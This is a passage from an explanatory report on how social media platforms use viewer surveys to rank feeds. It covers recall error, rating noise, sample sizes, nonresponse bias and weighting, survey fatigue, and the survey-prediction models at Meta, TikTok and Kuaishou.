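Most people overstated how much time they spent and understated how often they visited. Those who typed in a number of hours reported an average of about 4 a day, while the logged average was 1.3. Asking for minutes instead cut the average error from 189 minutes to 87, perhaps because people who are asked for hours assume that the normal answer is more than one. But asking for hours and minutes together produced the largest average error, 256 minutes.

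Facebook's logs may have missed much of the time that people spent watching longer videos, because the system stopped counting after 30 seconds without a click, scroll or keystroke. The missing time would make some people look as if they had exaggerated, but it doesn't explain why people reported too few visits.

On average, people rated their own accuracy between "somewhat" and "very", but these ratings were almost unrelated to their actual error. A platform therefore couldn't remove the inaccurate answers by keeping only the confident ones. On most questions, teenagers and young adults were less accurate than older people. Average errors in Thailand and the Philippines were about twice those in France, Australia and the UK.

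Twitter users did better on simpler facts. Pew Research Center's *What Twitter users say versus what they do* compared answers from a May 2021 survey with the respondents' accounts. When choosing from six ranges, 59% correctly identified how many accounts they followed, and 67% how many followers they had. Among people who used Twitter every day, 69% were right about the number of accounts they followed, compared with 49% of those who used it a few times a month or less.

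The same survey asked whether people had posted or reposted anything about a political or social issue in the past year. Of those who said no, 45% had posted at least one tweet that Pew's software classified as political, and 24% had posted five or more. Of those who said yes, 78% had posted at least one. Some who said no had presumably forgotten. Others may not have thought of their tweets as political, in which case the mismatch comes from the wording rather than from memory. Pew couldn't separate these explanations.

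Guess, Munger and colleagues (2018), in *How Accurate Are Survey Responses on Social Media and Politics?*, also compared self-reports with observed activity, in their case during the 2016 US election campaign. The two were generally correlated, but the errors for individuals were often large. Answers like these are more useful for describing a population than for personalizing a feed, which depends on information about each user.

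### Which surveys depend on memory

A question that appears right after a video asks for very little recall. Other surveys that platforms use ask for more:

| Survey | What people have to remember |
|---|---|
| Question in the feed right after a video | The video they have just watched |
| Session survey shown at the start of the next visit | Their previous visit |
| YouTube rating of a video from the past week | One video, up to a week later |
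| Meta's survey of bad experiences on Facebook and Instagram | Everything of that kind in the past seven days |
| "How many hours a day do you typically spend?" | Weeks of visits, added up and averaged |

Meta's TRIPS survey asks about experiences such as bullying, nudity and misinformation. People probably remember being bullied better than seeing a misleading headline, so the survey may undercount problems that are easier to forget. Questions about hours are the hardest to answer because people don't usually keep a running total. The errors in the Facebook study are therefore a poor guide to the errors in people's answers about a video they have just finished.

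People can also forget that they have seen a film. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied prompts on the film-rating site MovieLens that asked members to predict how they would rate films they hadn't seen. In 238 cases, the member had already rated the film at least 30 days earlier, typically about four years earlier. Some may have rated films without watching them, but many had probably forgotten. Their predictions still correlated 0.67 with their old ratings, so members who had forgotten a film could still roughly predict how much they would like it.

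Delay can sometimes be an advantage. Someone who rates a video the next morning may have forgotten the details, but they may also have got over the excitement that kept them watching. Their answer may then better reflect what they think the time was worth, although an immediate answer is better evidence of what they felt at the time.

### When the same person answers twice

People often contradict themselves even when the question stays the same. In 2009 Xavier Amatriain and his colleagues had people rate the same films at three different times, in varying orders, and the ratings often differed. Several studies have since repeated the exercise with films, trailers and the output of AI systems.

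*Neuroscientific User Models* (2018) describes a 2016 experiment in which 67 people watched trailers and rated five of them five times in a row. They gave the same rating every time in only 35% of cases. They used two different ratings in 50% of cases and three or more in 15%. Their taste can't have changed much during a single experiment, so most of the variation was probably noise.

On MovieLens, Chen, Zheng and Zhu found 1,444 cases in which a member had rated a film twice, typically about three years apart. The two ratings were identical 49% of the time and had a correlation of 0.86. That is quite consistent for such a long gap, especially since some members must have changed their minds.

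People are less consistent when they have little reason to prefer one option over another. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of answers from an AI assistant, then repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time overall, but 59% of the time when they had first called one answer only slightly better, which is not far above the 50% expected by chance. The sample was tiny, but the result led the researchers to test their models only on strong preferences.

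*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example from a public dataset of ratings of AI conversations. The user wrote "Hello" and the assistant offered to help, and the same person rated this exchange 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. It is hard to have a strong opinion about a greeting, but the form required a number. Ghafouri and colleagues call such an answer a non-attitude, a term from public opinion research for a response from someone who has no opinion to report. Many short videos are presumably about as memorable as a greeting, so survey answers about them may also be non-attitudes.

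Noise of this kind can also push averages in one direction. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful various requests to an AI would be, Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower out of 100, and concluded that the errors lean towards permissiveness. Part of the difference could simply come from random answers, which average around 50 and so look permissive when careful raters mostly answer 80. On a video platform, random answers would similarly lower the scores of the best videos and raise those of the worst.

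### How noise limits what a model can predict

Reliability is the share of the variation in a set of answers that comes from stable differences in opinion rather than from chance. Variation here means variance, the average squared distance from the mean. If each answer is a person's steady opinion plus a random error, then

reliability = variance of steady opinions ÷ variance of answers

When people answer a question twice and the errors on the two occasions are unrelated, the correlation between the two sets of answers estimates their reliability. For the MovieLens ratings, this estimate is about 0.86. Real changes in taste over three years would make it too low, and memories of the earlier rating would make it too high.

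No model can predict the random part of an answer. Even one that knew everyone's steady opinion exactly would only reach

highest possible correlation with the answers = √reliability

At a reliability of 0.86 the ceiling is 0.93. At 0.5 it is 0.71, and at 0.25 it is 0.5.

The ceiling on how well a model can predict a person's answers is higher than the correlation between that person's own two answers, because both answers contain errors and a perfect prediction contains none. Chen, Zheng and Zhu therefore call the agreement between repeat ratings "a reference, not a ceiling". The same applies to choices between two options. If 80% of the time people pick the option they steadily prefer, and their errors are independent, they will pick it both times in 64% of cases and the other option both times in 4%. They will then agree with themselves 68% of the time, the same figure as in the comparison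 of AI answers. A perfect model, which always predicts the preferred option, would match 80% of their choices.

Researchers sometimes compare models' accuracy with how consistently people repeat their own answers. For *Twin-2K-500* (2025), Toubia, Gui and colleagues had 2,058 Americans answer some of the questions in a long survey again at least two weeks later. The second answers matched the first with an average accuracy of 81.7%, with partial credit for near misses on numerical questions. Language models that imitated individual respondents reached 71.7%, which *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports as about 88% of the human benchmark. The benchmark is a fair reference, but a model could in principle score above 100% of it.

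The ceiling applies to measured accuracy, and a model may predict users' steady opinions better than its score suggests. Random errors in the training answers partly cancel out when there are enough answers, so a model can learn that a group of viewers likes cooking videos even if many individual answers are wrong. But a model needs more answers to learn this from a noisy question, and most platforms have few.

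One platform's predictions typically correlated with actual answers at only around 0.2, and noise in the answers probably isn't the main reason. Noise would hold a perfect model to 0.2 only if the answers' reliability were 0.04, meaning that 96% of the variation in them was chance. Answers to an in-feed survey may well be noisier than film ratings, but that would be a very large difference. To estimate the highest correlation any model could reach on its survey question, a platform could show a small sample of users the same video and survey twice, some days apart.

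Reliable answers can still be false. Someone who tends to agree with any statement, a habit called acquiescence, will answer consistently whatever the truth is. *Improving social media measurement in surveys* (Kuru and Pasek, 2016) found that acquiescence had made many agree-or-disagree scales of Facebook use look more reliable than they were. Someone who sincerely but wrongly believes they love lectures could also give the same answer every time.

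Ranking by behaviour has the same problem. People may click by accident or leave a video running while they cook. *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* (2025) argues that clicks and viewing times are noisier signs of preference than ratings, because they are harder to interpret than deliberate feedback. But platforms have far more of this data, which helps them average out the noise.

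### Why overall satisfaction rarely moves

Ranking changes often have little effect on answers to user-level surveys, because satisfaction with a whole platform also depends on friends, advertisements, past experience and mood, and a typical ranking change replaces only some of the posts. Facebook's move to "meaningful social interactions" was one of its largest ranking changes. Yet even in large samples, it had barely significant or no significant effects on people's satisfaction with the feed, its relevance, and whether it showed the people who mattered to them. Ranking changes also generally had no significant effect on whether users thought Facebook cared about them.

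According to Cunningham and colleagues, ranking typically changes broad outcomes such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. The standard deviation measures how much answers typically differ from the average. If it is one point on a five-point scale, an effect of 0.02 standard deviations is equivalent to 2 in every 100 people raising their answer by one point while nobody else changes theirs.

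To detect such an effect, a platform compares two equal groups of users, one with the old ranking and one with the new. The usual standard is a test at the 5% level, which means accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect, and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The number of answers needed in each group is then

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

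where d is the effect in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. For d = 0.02, this gives 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.0004 = 39,200. If 2% of people reply, the platform has to ask nearly 2 million people in each group.

| Effect (standard deviations) | Answers needed per group | People to ask per group if 2% reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 392 | 19,600 |
| 0.05 | 6,272 | 313,600 |
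| 0.02 | 39,200 | 1,960,000 |
| 0.01 | 156,800 | 7,840,000 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes a sample four times as large. Reply rates can also be lower than 2%; MovieLens members, for example, answered only 1.2% of 3 million prompts. At a 1.2% reply rate, detecting an effect of 0.02 would take about 3.3 million prompts per group.

Sample size affects how to interpret the two Facebook results mentioned earlier. If 30% of people had reported the highest level of satisfaction under the old ranking, the 0.5% increase would have raised the share to 30.15%, and Facebook would have needed about 1.5 million answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If the survey of 100,000 people that found no difference in well-being had two equal groups, it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.018 standard deviations and could easily have missed one half that size.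 An effect that small would mean little to any one person but might still matter across billions of users.

Platforms can make these tests more sensitive by surveying the same people before and after a change, which lets them subtract much of the stable difference between individuals. If the two sets of answers have a correlation of 0.6, the required sample falls by 36%, from 39,200 to about 25,100 per group, although each person has to answer twice.

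Narrower questions also help, because ranking has more influence over the things they cover. When Instagram tested hiding the number of likes, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2% while general well-being didn't measurably change. One platform at the workshop said it was possible to reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers but quite difficult to improve well-being in general. Another suggested asking about a single session, as a compromise between asking about one video and asking about life as a whole.

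An effect that is small on average can also be large for a few people. An effect of 0.02 standard deviations across all users might be an effect of 0.2 on one user in ten, such as people with an eating disorder who see many diet videos. If the platform knows in advance which users to study, it needs only 392 answers from them in each group being compared. If it searches many subgroups afterwards, it should expect about one in twenty to show a significant effect by chance.

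## Who answers, who does not, and who stops taking care

These sample sizes are based on the assumption that the people who reply are a random sample of the people whose opinions the platform wants. In practice, the platform chooses which viewings to ask about, viewers choose whether to reply, and some who reply barely read the question. Each of these steps can make the answers differ from what all viewers would have said. Survey researchers call the error nonresponse bias when it arises because the people who answer differ from those who don't.

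### Which viewings get a question

Kuaishou gets few survey answers because it shows a questionnaire on only about 0.5% of video views, and viewers answer fewer than 2% of the questionnaires they see. Li and colleagues explain that the app rarely shows questionnaires because they interrupt people.

Kuaishou also asks the question only after someone has watched seven seconds or half of the video, so that people judge something they have seen. Suppose the app shows a clip to 1,000 people, 700 swipe away within three seconds, and 80% of the other 300 would say they were satisfied. The clip's survey score is 80%, although only 240 of the 1,000 stayed and liked it. The early exits appear in the app's watch-time data but don't affect the survey score.

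Either condition is enough, so a viewer can get the question about a ten-minute video after watching seven seconds, or about 1% of it.

In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta (2026) showed surveys at random, whether the person had watched the video, engaged with it or skipped it. A playable thumbnail above the question let people check what they were rating. This method reaches the people whom Kuaishou's rule leaves out, but someone who skipped after one second may be judging little more than the opening frame.

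Kuaishou's answers estimate how much people like a video once they have watched enough to judge it, while Meta's come closer to measuring how people feel about being shown it. Because a platform has to decide what to show, one that uses Kuaishou's rule also needs to estimate how many people will keep watching.

Random selection can still favour frequent users. When a platform picks viewing sessions at random, as Facebook Reels does, someone who opens the app ten times a day is ten times as likely to get a question as someone who opens it once. Weighting the answers should correct for this, but Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) still lists "reducing bias in survey sampling and delivery" as future work.

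### Happier people reply more often

In *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues (2020) studied a large commercial recommender at Google that asks users to rate an item from their recent history. Users answered roughly 2% of the surveys. When the researchers grouped surveys by score, the groups with higher scores had higher response rates.

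There are two possible explanations. People may be more likely to answer after a good video than a bad one. Or regular users may both like the service more and be more willing to answer its questions, whatever they have just watched. An unanswered survey has no score, so the researchers could only compare groups, which can't show which explanation is right. The difference matters because a platform can correct for the second but usually not for the first.

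### Counting the rarer answers more

The standard correction is inverse propensity weighting, which counts each answer in proportion to one over the estimated probability that the person would give it. Suppose a platform surveys 500 frequent users and 500 occasional ones:

| | Frequent users | Occasional users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People asked | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Truly satisfied | 400 (80%) | 100 (20%) | 500 (50%) |
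| Chance of replying | 4% | 1% | |
| Replies | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Satisfied replies | 16 | 1 | 17 (68%) |
| Weight per reply | 25 | 100 | |
| Weighted replies | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Weighted satisfied replies | 400 | 100 | 500 (50%) |

The raw answers put satisfaction at 68%, because four-fifths of them come from frequent users. Each frequent user who replies stands for 25 people and each occasional user for 100, and with these weights the estimate returns to the true 50%. As a formula:

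weighted share = sum of (answer ÷ p) ÷ sum of (1 ÷ p)

Here an answer is 1 for "satisfied" and 0 otherwise, and p is a person's probability of replying. A satisfied person adds 1/p to the top sum if they reply and nothing if they don't. Since they reply with probability p, they add p × 1/p = 1 on average. Everyone therefore counts equally in the long run, however rarely they answer surveys.

The weighted result is unstable when few people reply. In the example, five people represent all the occasional users, and if one of them changed their answer, the estimate would move by 10 percentage points. Christakopoulou and colleagues therefore capped the weights, using the 25th and 75th percentiles of predicted response rates as limits. If the 25th percentile were 1%, someone with a 0.25% chance of replying would get a weight of 100 instead of 400. Capping makes the estimate more stable but leaves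 some of the bias.

### When weighting cannot help

Suppose a platform has no data showing any difference among its 1,000 users. Half are satisfied, and satisfied users reply to its survey 4% of the time, while dissatisfied users reply 1% of the time. The platform receives 20 satisfied answers and 5 dissatisfied ones, so the raw result is 80% satisfied when the true share is 50%.

The platform knows only that 25 of 1,000 people replied, so it estimates everyone's chance of replying at 2.5% and gives every answer a weight of 40. The weighted result is still 80% satisfied. The right weights would be 25 for satisfied people and 100 for dissatisfied ones, but the platform cannot learn them from these data, because it would have received the same 25 answers if 80% of its users were satisfied and everyone replied at the same rate.

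Weighting works only if replies are what statisticians call missing at random. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (Yildiz, Safyan and Harper, 2019) gives two requirements for this. Replying must be unrelated to satisfaction among people with the same observed characteristics, and everyone must have some chance of replying. The example above fails the first requirement. Kuaishou's survey fails the second for people who swipe away at once, because they never see the question, so no weight can represent them.

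Even a bias that weighting can't remove may leave the ranking intact. If satisfied viewers are four times as likely to reply as dissatisfied ones, the raw scores become:

| Truly satisfied | Share of replies that say "satisfied" |
|---|---|
| 20% | 50% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 80% | 94% |

All of the scores are too high and the gaps between them are distorted, but the videos stay in the right order. The 30-point gap between the second and third videos shrinks to 14, so the survey scores separate them less when the ranking formula adds them to other scores.

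Survey scores can rank videos in the wrong order when the link between satisfaction and replying differs from video to video. Suppose 60% of viewers are satisfied with a news report and are as likely to reply as dissatisfied viewers, while 40% are satisfied with a prank clip but are four times as likely to reply as dissatisfied viewers. Among those who reply, 60% are satisfied with the news report and 73% with the prank clip.

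Researchers can show that their weights balance the characteristics they measured. Bakhshi and colleagues used age, region, time on the platform and activity level, and after weighting, the differences on all of these were below a tenth of a standard deviation. This is good evidence that young people, for example, no longer counted for too much, but it does not show whether people who disliked a video were less likely to reply than similar people who enjoyed it.

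### What TikTok's equation leaves out

TikTok's engineers faced the same problem and built what they call a survey-submit model. Yu and colleagues begin with this equation:

P(like | shown) = P(like | answers) × P(answers | shown)

The vertical bar means "given that". If "like" means that the user taps "I like it" in the survey, the equation is correct, because to do that a person has to answer and then choose that option. But the paper presents it as a formula for predicting whether a user likes the item, and people can like a video without answering a survey about it. The full version is

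P(like) = P(like | answers) × P(answers) + P(like | doesn't answer) × P(doesn't answer)

If 2% of users answer and 80% of those like the video, then 1.6% of all users are known to like it. Among the 98% who don't answer, anywhere from none to all could like it. Without an assumption about them, the true share of users who like the video could be anywhere from 1.6% to 99.6%.

TikTok's survey-submit model estimates each user's chance of answering a survey from demographic information, characteristics of the video and the number of surveys the user has submitted before. That number is among the most important inputs. TikTok then weights each answer by one over the estimated chance, which corrects for differences between frequent and occasional users. If liking a video makes people more likely to answer, the weighting corrects for this only to the extent that the model's inputs reveal who liked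 it.

### Testing the correction on people who did answer

Yu and colleagues report large gains in accuracy for users who are reluctant to answer. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher dislike score to a randomly chosen "I don't like it" answer than to a randomly chosen other answer. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1.

| Satisfaction survey answers | AUC without weighting | AUC with weighting |
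|---|---|---|
| All users | 0.742 | 0.766 |
| Quarter least likely to answer | 0.710 | 0.855 |
| Next quarter | 0.671 | 0.717 |

The model's predictions can be scored only for users who answered, so the "reluctant" users in the table are those who answered anyway. They may be unusual among reluctant users. The paper gives no sample sizes for these groups, which are probably small. On another question, about sexually suggestive videos, the unweighted model predicted 74% too few complaints from the most reluctant quarter of users, and the weighted model still predicted 46% too few.

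Another comparison in the paper depends less on who answers surveys. The researchers measured how well the satisfaction predictions separated videos that a user liked, shared or saved from those they didn't, which they could do even for people who had never answered a survey. Adding the weighting to a model that already had other improvements raised this score from 0.712 to 0.717. People who press "like" are also a selected group, but the buttons are always available, so this much smaller gain is probably the better guide to how much the weighting helps with people who don't answer surveys.

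In live tests, the weighted model reduced the share of survey answers in which respondents called a video sexual by 1.4%. The reduction was 3.9% when the researchers also weighted the answers used to measure the result, which they took as validation. But the same survey-submit model produced the weights for both training and measurement, so if its estimates of who doesn't answer are wrong, the adjusted result is wrong too.

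Christakopoulou and colleagues tested their weighting in much the same way. Errors fell among people with a low predicted chance of answering, but the researchers again measured this only on surveys that people had answered. In a live experiment, dissatisfying experiences decreased significantly overall, and most in groups with low response rates, but rose slightly in the group that answered most often. The researchers formed these groups by putting users into random buckets and sorting the buckets by response rate, so luck probably explains some of the difference in their response rates.

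These experiments give platforms a reason to use weighting, since both companies' measures improved, but they can't show how much bias remains among people who never answer.

### Reading the conversations that nobody rated

Researchers can sometimes learn about people who don't answer a survey from other records of them. Hong and Potteiger (2026), in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, studied 8,880 customer-support conversations at a consumer-goods company, of which customers had rated 537, or 6%. They used the language model GPT-4.1 to predict each customer's satisfaction from the transcript, on a scale of 1 to 5. The predictions averaged 3.62 for the rated conversations and 2.91 for the unrated ones.

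Both averages are predictions, so the gap doesn't reflect a difference in how the two groups used the scale. But the researchers could check the model only on rated conversations, where its predictions had a correlation of 0.65 with the customers' own scores. The model could systematically score unrated conversations too low, for instance because a customer who gets a quick answer may leave without saying thanks. The gap may also partly reflect who saw a request for a rating, since the data include both chats and phone calls.

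The study is good evidence that unrated conversations go worse on average, because the model also scored them worse on customer effort and quality of help. It is weaker evidence that the difference is exactly 0.71 points. Hong and Potteiger work at Dimension Labs, whose software produced the predictions, though they acknowledge the lack of checks at the low end.

This would be harder for a video platform, because a support customer explains the problem in words, while a viewer leaves only behaviour such as watch time and skips. If the platform infers satisfaction from that behaviour, it is again relying on the data that the survey was supposed to correct.

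### A new feature can change who replies

Randomized experiments do not remove the problem. When a platform randomly gives half its users a new version of the feed, the two groups start out alike, but the new version can change which users answer the survey.

Yildiz and colleagues at Google simulated a new version that had no effect on satisfaction but raised the response rate from 9% to 15% and changed which sorts of people replied. Comparing the answers falsely showed a difference of 7 percentage points in satisfaction. A team that judges a launch by TikTok's "survey like rate" could make the same mistake.

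The researchers then tried several corrections. In the first set of tests, the corrections used exact data on the two characteristics that influenced both satisfaction and whether people replied. In the second, they used only distorted versions of that data, which is closer to what a platform would have. The table gives errors in percentage points. "Average" is how far off the correction was across thousands of simulated experiments, and "typical" is the median error in a single experiment.

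| Method | Exact data: average | Exact data: typical | Distorted data: average | Distorted data: typical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 5.7 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Predicting the missing answers | 0.1 | 6.1 | 3.0 | 10 |
| Adversarial balancing | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

Inverse propensity weighting removed little of the error, even with exact data. Predicting each nonrespondent's answer from their characteristics was right on average but about 6 points off in a typical experiment, so a team running a single test would have gained little. Adversarial balancing, which adjusts the weights until a classifier cannot easily distinguish respondents from the whole group, did best in a typical experiment.

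This was one invented example with 10,000 users and about 1,200 replies, so the sizes of the errors won't carry over to real platforms. But it shows that a method can be correct in theory and still fail at a realistic sample size. Before trusting a survey result from an experiment, a team can at least compare the response rates in the two groups. A large difference is a warning, although equal rates don't guarantee that the same kinds of people replied.

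### Why a quarter of a million answers can be worth ten

Surveying more people doesn't correct for a difference in response rates. Suppose half of a platform's users are satisfied, and satisfied users reply at a rate of 4% while dissatisfied users reply at 1%. If the platform surveyed 10 million users instead of 1,000, it would get about 250,000 answers, but 80% of them would still come from satisfied users. The margin of error would be below 0.2 percentage points, so the estimate would look precise despite being 30 points too high.

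*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley et al., 2021) compared survey estimates of COVID-19 vaccination with official records. One survey recruited people through Facebook and collected about 250,000 responses a week. By May 2021, it overestimated the share of adults who had received a first dose by 17 percentage points. A well-sampled online panel of about 1,000 people came much closer.

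The paper splits the error of a survey average into three parts:

error = ρ × √((N − n) ÷ n) × σ

N is the size of the population, n is the number of answers, and σ is the standard deviation of whatever the survey measures. The remaining term, ρ, is the correlation across the whole population between answering the survey and having the characteristic it measures, such as being vaccinated. In a random sample, ρ is zero on average.

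With about 255 million American adults and 250,000 answers, the square root is about 32. For a yes-or-no question with a fairly even split, σ is about 0.5. A correlation of only 0.17 ÷ (32 × 0.5), or about 0.01, is then enough to produce an error of 0.17, and a correlation that small is far too weak to notice in most data. A simple random sample has a typical error of σ ÷ √n, which is 0.17 when n is about 9, so by this measure the 250,000 answers were about as accurate as 9 random ones.

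As the number of people who don't answer grows, a smaller correlation is enough to cause the same error. For a platform with a billion views and 10,000 answers, the square root of views per answer is about 316, so a correlation of 0.001 is enough to shift the average by 16 points.

The survey's organizers had already weighted the answers by age and gender. That weighting can't remove differences between vaccinated and unvaccinated people of the same age and gender, so most of the problem remained.

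More answers still help a platform, because it trains its ranking model to tell videos apart, not to estimate one national average. They reduce random error and let the model learn about less common videos and users. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues summarize had found that the same survey model worked better for some users and subjects than for others, and gave cats and politics as an example. They suggested that platforms might need to collect extra answers where the model does badly. But extra answers about politics will also be unrepresentative if only enthusiasts reply.

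A platform could also use a small sample to measure the bias. Suppose 2% of people normally reply, and 80% of them are satisfied. The platform then offers a small payment to another group picked at random, which raises the response rate to 10% and lowers the satisfied share to 60%. If everyone who would have replied for nothing also replies for money, the extra 8% are (0.10 × 60 − 0.02 × 80) ÷ 0.08 = 55% satisfied. People who reply only when paid are evidently less satisfied than those who reply for nothing, which the platform could not have learned by reweighting its old answers. The other 90% are still unknown, and payment may itself make people more generous or more careless in their answers.

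### When people get tired of answering

Survey fatigue is the fall in response rate, or in the care people take, as they face more questions. Some people give up partway through. Others keep going but choose answers at random or pick the same option for a whole block of questions (which researchers call straight-lining).

In 2009 Mirta Galesic and Michael Bosnjak tested the effects of questionnaire length by telling people that a web questionnaire would take 10, 20 or 30 minutes and by varying the order of its questions. The longer the stated length, the fewer people started and finished. Whatever their subject, later questions got faster, shorter and more uniform answers. An in-feed survey with a single question avoids most of these problems, but a user may see that question many times.

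There is less evidence on how often a platform can safely ask. Gudrun Eisele and colleagues had 163 students answer questionnaires of either 30 or 60 questions on their phones, three, six or nine times a day, for two weeks. Longer questionnaires led to fewer replies and more careless ones, but more frequent questionnaires did not. That is encouraging for platforms that ask one short question at a time. But the students had agreed to take part in a study, and people watching videos have not, so the result may not apply to them.

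People may ignore even a short and infrequent survey. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (Higley, Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes POPROX, a research platform that emails subscribers a personalized news digest every day. It also sends a short weekly survey that changes subject over a five-week cycle and uses only one question for each thing it measures. Even so, the team reported "very low engagement" and was considering paying people to answer. The team did not compare different lengths or frequencies, so the subscribers may have been uninterested from the start rather than tired of answering.

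Some people who do reply aren't trying to rate anything. Hong and Potteiger read 83 conversations in which the customer's rating and the model's prediction differed by at least two points, and judged that six of the ratings were probably noise. One customer called the assistant very helpful but gave it the lowest score, explaining that they had just wanted to press something.

Most survey answers on Kuaishou are probably not careless. Li and colleagues found that people engaged significantly less than usual with videos they said they were dissatisfied with, and more than usual with videos they said they were satisfied with. If most people had answered at random, their answers would have had little connection with their behaviour. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that some TikTok users may answer randomly and leave the problem to future work.

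Carelessness can reverse a ranking when some audiences are more tired of surveys than others. Suppose 80% of a video's viewers like it, but half of all its viewers are tired of surveys and tap "yes" or "no" at random. The video scores ½ × 80% + ½ × 50% = 65%. It ranks below a video that 70% of a more attentive audience like. Heavy users see the most surveys, so the videos they watch may be the most affected.

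Weighting answers to correct for nonresponse can amplify careless ones. Someone with a 0.5% chance of replying gets a weight of 200, compared with 25 for someone who replies 4% of the time. If the rarer respondent's answer was an accidental tap, it counts eight times as much as a considered answer from the other person. Capping the weights reduces this effect, but also limits how far the platform can correct for people who seldom answer.

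A platform could try to prevent survey fatigue by no longer asking people who never reply. This would annoy fewer users and waste fewer questionnaires. But those people would have no chance of replying, and weighting could no longer account for them if their opinions changed.

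## What a model learns when it predicts the missing answers

Even with the right weights, survey answers cover so little of the feed that the ranking formula nearly always uses a model's estimate of what the viewer would say. The algorithm therefore optimizes for the estimate. It promotes a video that viewers would regret if the model predicts approval, and gives no boost to one they would praise if the model fails to predict that.

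These models also take many of their inputs from engagement data, so their predicted answers may mostly measure engagement. If so, the platform has gained little by surveying users.

### A small layer on a large engagement model

Meta uses the User True Interest Survey (UTIS) model to predict survey answers for Facebook Reels. The model learns from viewers' ratings of how well a video matches their interests. Engineers reduce these ratings to two classes, roughly "match" and "no match", to simplify the model and remove some random variation.

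Facebook already had a large ranking model that predicts many actions at once. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, a page updated in June 2026, lists some of the main predictions behind the feed. All of them are about behaviour, such as how long someone will watch a reel and how likely they are to like it, hide it or ask to see less like it. Thousands of survey answers a day would be too few to train a second model of that size, so the engineers added a small layer that only has to learn how to combine the large model's predictions with some new features describing the user's behaviour and interests and the content of the video.

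The resulting probability raises or lowers the video's score in the final ranking formula. Meta also uses the predictions earlier, to decide which videos become candidates. Some of the models that fetch candidates learn from UTIS predictions as if they were real answers, so a mistake in the small layer can exclude a video before the final ranking.

### What a precision of 63.2% means

Meta compared UTIS with an older rule of thumb for guessing people's interests. Overall accuracy was 71.5% with UTIS, up from 59.5% with the rule of thumb. Precision, the share of videos flagged as matches that viewers also rated as matches, rose from 48.3% to 63.2%. Recall, the share of videos viewers rated as matches that the model flagged, rose from 45.4% to 66.1%.

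Together, these figures imply that viewers rated about 39% of the videos as matches. For every 1,000 rated videos, the results were then roughly as follows:

| | Older rule | UTIS |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as a match | 369 | 411 |
| Flagged, and the viewer agreed | 178 | 260 |
| Flagged, but the viewer disagreed | 191 | 151 |
| Matches it failed to flag | 215 | 133 |

About 37 of every 100 videos that UTIS flags are not matches. That is much better than the older rule, which got 52 wrong, or flagging at random, which would get 61 wrong. But the older rule was a weak baseline, because Meta could have beaten its accuracy by never flagging anything, which would have been right about 61% of the time.

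The ranking formula uses the probability itself, so a video with a 90% chance of being a match can gain more than one with a 55% chance. But a large share of the videos that benefit will still be ones the viewer doesn't consider a match.

Meta then ran a live test with more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. If the 5.4% is a relative change and 39% of ratings were high before, the new share is about 41%, or two more high ratings per hundred. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of the platform's content rules fell by 0.34%. The engineers had trained the model to predict survey ratings, so they could expect at least those ratings to improve. The improvement shows that the predictions were good enough to change the feed in the intended direction.

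### Kuaishou's separate path for rare answers

Kuaishou's engineers were worried that a few survey answers would have no effect on a model that also learns from a huge number of clicks and watch times. Their system, EASQ, gives the answers some parameters of their own. (Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns.) Li and colleagues use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a technique best known from adapting language models. If a layer of the main model multiplies its input x by a large table of numbers W, LoRA adds a second, much smaller term:

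output = Wx + BAx

Here A and B are narrow tables. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers, while A and B together might contain 16,000. Training on survey answers adjusts A and B, and training on behavioural data adjusts W. The part of the system that predicts behaviour can use the output of the small path through A and B, but behavioural data can't change that path. Similarly, the part that predicts survey answers uses the main model's output without changing the model.

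This alone would give Kuaishou two sets of predictions, one for behaviour and one for satisfaction. A further training objective moves the first towards the second. It takes pairs of videos in which the survey answers favour one over the other, and measures each network's "lead", meaning the logarithm of the preferred video's score divided by the other's. The quantity that training tries to make small is

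loss = −log σ(0.1 × (main model's lead − survey network's lead))

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the main model puts more distance between the two videos, and the push is strongest when its lead is smaller than the survey network's. Li and colleagues adapted this from direct preference optimization, a method for training language models on people's choices between two answers.

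EASQ ranks the feed only by the main model's score, which the survey answers have already altered during training. Unlike Meta's formula, it therefore has no separate survey term whose weight an outsider could ask about.

The live test lasted seven days in two parts of the app and used 5.1% of the main traffic. The table shows changes compared with the existing model:

| | First setting | Second setting |
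|---|---|---|
| Watch time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Videos viewed | +0.63% | +0.84% |
| Likes | +0.50% | +0.24% |
| Forwards | +2.18% | +2.05% |
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.04% | +0.04% |

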